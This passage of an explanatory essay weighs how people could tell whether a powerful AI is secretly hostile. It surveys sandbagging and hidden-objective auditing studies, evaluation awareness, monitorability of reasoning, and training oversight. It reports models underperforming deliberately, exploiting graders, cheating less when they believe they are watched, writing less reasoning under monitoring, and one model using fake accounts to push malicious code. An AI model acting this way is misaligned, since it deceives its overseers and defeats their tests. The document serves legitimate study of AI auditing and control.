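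In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective. The objective was to earn high scores from the program that developers use to grade models in training, including by exploiting that program's known quirks. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three found it. Those three could examine the model's internal workings and its training data. The fourth could only send the model messages and read its replies, roughly the access the department would have to the guardian.

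A harder game followed in December of that year. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) studied sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. Sandbagging could hide dangerous abilities from developers who test for them. One team trained five models. Some underperformed on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, which let the researchers prove that the ability was still there. The others were honest but could have odd habits, such as using too many double negatives, so auditors who accused every strange model would sometimes be wrong.

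The auditors, a team of three or four people, had 160 working hours to study the models' answers, try different prompts and use probes to look inside the models for signs of deception. They classified one of the five models correctly. They wrongly flagged all three honest models and missed one of the two sandbagging ones. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models further, they classified two of the five correctly. Random guessing would have got two and a half right on average.

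The probes did better than studying the answers, and correctly identified one of the sandbagging models. But they also raised false alarms, and the auditors had trouble telling when to trust them. Training a model on a single correct example from the test in question worked best, and restored every sandbagging model to full strength. It also improved some of the honest models, so it was more useful for restoring performance than for identifying which models were sandbagging. Like the methods for removing a backdoor without finding it, this one is limited by what the auditors know, since they need the right answer to at least one question. Taylor and colleagues caution that ten models, counting a trial round, and one team of auditors are too few to estimate how often such methods succeed. Models with a password may also be easier to restore than models that underperform for reasons of their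 own.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested auditing on a larger scale in *AuditBench*, using an AI to audit other models. They planted 14 kinds of behaviour, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country. Combining two methods of planting each behaviour with two of training the model not to confess it produced 56 models. The AI investigator questioned each model at length and then made ten guesses about what was hidden. The researchers counted a success if any guess was right, and they ran the test 16 times for each model with each set of tools.

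With an ordinary chat interface, the investigator succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time. The best tool, which used a helper model to write many different texts for the suspect model to continue, raised this to 58.0 per cent. The results varied a good deal by behaviour. With chat alone, the investigator found a planted concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts, but a tendency to defer to users in only 17 of 64.

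Tools that used the models' internals helped less than one might expect. Some did better than chat on the easier models, but none matched the best tool that worked from outside, and one meant to make models more honest lowered the success rate to 22.3 per cent. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the investigator often failed to make good use of a tool that revealed relevant evidence. Sometimes it hardly used the tool or missed the important part of the output. The best tool lost most of its advantage on the models that were hardest to audit.

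These figures are probably generous, because the investigator knew there was something to find and had ten guesses, whereas the department would not know whether there was anything to find. The more serious gap for the department's calculation is that AuditBench has no innocent models, so it doesn't measure how often the investigator would accuse one. The department needs that rate as well as the detection rate. In the sandbagging game, the auditors caught one of the two guilty models in their first attempt, but they also accused every innocent one.

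The aims of a real model aren't known independently, so test results can't be checked against them. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) looked for attempts by four leading models to sabotage safety research and confirmed none. They work at the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models. This is some evidence that the models do not commonly sabotage research in such settings. How much we can infer about the models' aims depends on whether a model that wanted to sabotage research would have tried it there, which depends partly on whether the model thought it was being tested.

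### Systems that suspect a test

Evaluation awareness, an AI system's recognition that it is being tested, was until recently a largely theoretical concern. Kovařík and colleagues reproduce an early example from Anthropic's Claude 3.7. The model was answering biology questions, and its documentation warned that a high score would prevent its release. In its written reasoning, it planned to get some answers wrong, then wondered whether the test was really of its honesty. It gave the right answers, so anyone who saw only those would have concluded that the model was honest.

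By December 2026, AI models routinely suspected that they were being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) summarises the institute's pre-release tests of leading models. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news account of the findings, in 96 per cent of the runs in one test Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading that reasoning.

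A model can consider whether it is in a test without concluding that it is or acting any differently, so the 96 per cent is easy to misread. The figure also comes only from tests. If Mythos 5.2 were just as suspicious during ordinary work, its suspicion would not help it tell the two apart, and, like the coding assistant, it would have to behave well everywhere in case somebody was checking. A difference between its suspicions in tests and in real use would undermine the tests.

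Asking a model whether it thinks it is being tested may not be enough to measure whether it recognises tests. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for its predecessor, but revealed that it knew in only 2.3 per cent of interactions, down from 11 per cent.

The evidence on whether awareness of being tested changes behaviour is mixed. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports an experiment on tasks that offered a chance to cheat. In some runs, the prompt included a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark measuring behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 per cent of runs without the line and 7 per cent with it. The rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. The experiment took a couple of days and the result is tentative,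 but it is what one would expect if the newer model behaves better when it thinks its behaviour is being measured.

Anthropic audited Mythos 5.2 with tools that read the model's internal activity. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that awareness of being tested appeared to shape a real choice in 43 per cent of the transcripts, up from between 32 and 36 per cent for three earlier models. It criticises the company for not reporting whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, a reader knows that the test results are distorted but cannot correct for it.

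Tests can also make a model look less safe than it is in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' choices in OpenAI's safety tests with their choices in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for improved its score if the explanation was right and lowered it if the explanation was wrong. Many of the failures may therefore have come from models misunderstanding what the testers wanted.

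This is reassuring about those six models, and counts against assuming that every good result is a performance. It is less reassuring about the guardian. If a system scores well when it knows what the examiners are looking for, tests whose purpose it can easily work out are a poor way to examine it, and a maker far more capable than the department would nearly always know what the department wanted to see.

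A dispute from October 2026 shows how hard it is to interpret an improvement in a model's behaviour. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs of an AISI security test. In one case it used fake accounts to press a developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better when the investigators tested them. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagreed about why. The newer models may have been trained better, or they may have been better at recognising a test. Both explanations fit the test results, so the results cannot settle the disagreement.

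### Temptation, reasoning and training

The department would learn most from seeing what the guardian does when it could gain from betrayal and believes that nobody is watching. If a hostile guardian would take such an opportunity nine times in ten, then seeing the guardian pass one up lowers the chance that it is hostile from 10 per cent to 1.1 per cent. The chance would fall less after 50 clean products if a hostile guardian spoiled only one in 100.

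It is difficult to make the guardian believe that the opportunity is real. If the test has only a one in ten chance of fooling it, a hostile guardian would decline the opportunity 91 per cent of the time, so seeing it decline lowers the chance that it is hostile only to 9.2 per cent. Kovařík and colleagues see this as a race, because better AI will help people to build realistic tests but will also be better at telling them from reality. They think nobody yet knows which side will gain more. A department whose best tools are much weaker than the guardian is unlikely to fool it, and if the department borrowed tools from the guardian, the guardian would know about the test.

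To be convincing, a temptation also has to be real, and no responsible department would give a guardian a real chance to seize a city's water supply. Fake temptations will usually be smaller and safer than the opportunity a patient guardian is waiting for, and the guardian loses little by declining all of them.

Developers can search records of what their systems have already done instead of staging tests. After its security incidents, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. An earlier, narrower search had missed one of the four. Such records help developers catch frequent misbehaviour, but they contain nothing about a betrayal that has not happened yet. For such a search, the guardian would also have to open its laboratory's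 records, which contain the dangerous research.

The maker's reasoning is another source of evidence about its intentions. A maker that was waiting for an opportunity to do harm would presumably have to think about it at some point, and someone who could read its reasoning could discover the plan before it acted. Current language models often write out their reasoning before they act, and developers use other AI systems to monitor it.

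Models' written reasoning is becoming less informative. AISI measured how hard a mathematics problem models could solve without writing out any steps. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition mathematics student about 40 minutes, while no model that AISI had tested before got beyond about six minutes. A model that can do more reasoning internally writes less of it down. OpenAI also found that its AI agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

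Researchers can also try to read a model's internal activity directly, whether or not it writes anything down. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys this work and argues that safety measures based on behaviour are unreliable against a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims, which is a strong reason to look inside. But it also says it is unclear whether current methods are good enough for the failures that matter most, and warns that a partial or mistaken understanding can create false confidence. The auditing games support this caution, since probes flagged innocent models and several internal tools helped AuditBench's investigator little.

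Reading the guardian's reasoning to check its intentions would also expose the knowledge it is hiding. As with the AI checkers, a tool could read the reasoning and release only a verdict. But people would have to build and test that tool on systems they understood, and nobody could be sure that it still worked on a mind that had discovered a good deal of new biology.

People could also examine how the guardian was trained. Training that repeatedly rewarded deception would be a reason for suspicion, even if every product since has been perfect. People would have reason for more confidence if the training was careful and outsiders watched it throughout, and the guardian could not have produced the record of its training by behaving well for inspectors later.

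AI developers already use this kind of argument. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic calls it "very unlikely" that its models have severe and pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. Besides tests, it relies on its experience with earlier models and on how it trained the current ones. It gives the training modest weight, judging it only "somewhat unlikely" that its particular training processes would have produced such misalignment. It also accepts that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes, which would weaken the tests of both earlier and current models.

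Outsiders have recently gained a closer view of how AI models are developed. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the finished model could not have caught some recent incidents, because these arose much earlier in development. In November the organisation, which studies deception by AI systems, announced in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that six of its staff would spend four months inside OpenAI. Among other things, they will examine whether training gives models an incentive to undermine the people controlling them or to tamper with the training of their successors. OpenAI has agreed to let them publicly describe the limits on their access.

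Unlike testing only the finished system, watching its training gives people a chance to detect hostile aims before the system learns to hide them well. A hostile system may give itself away at this stage, as Claude 3.7 did by writing down its plan to fail.

People can know how a system learned without knowing what it learned. Barez and colleagues make this point about neural networks in general, whose developers design the training procedure but still cannot say what the finished network has learned. The digital organisms are a small example, because their designers chose the selection rule and got the opposite of what they wanted. Earlier AI systems might also build a guardian, in which case its training records would be only as trustworthy as the systems that kept them.

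People could study the guardian's training records from before it began its hazardous research without learning any of the results, which they could not do with its products or its reasoning. These records bear directly on the 10 per cent chance of hostility that the department started with. If they justified starting at 1 per cent instead, the chance that the guardian was hostile and waiting would be no more than 1 per cent. No number of air cleaners that pass inspection could lower it that far. The records would not show how the guardian may have changed since then, during years of work that no person has been allowed to see.
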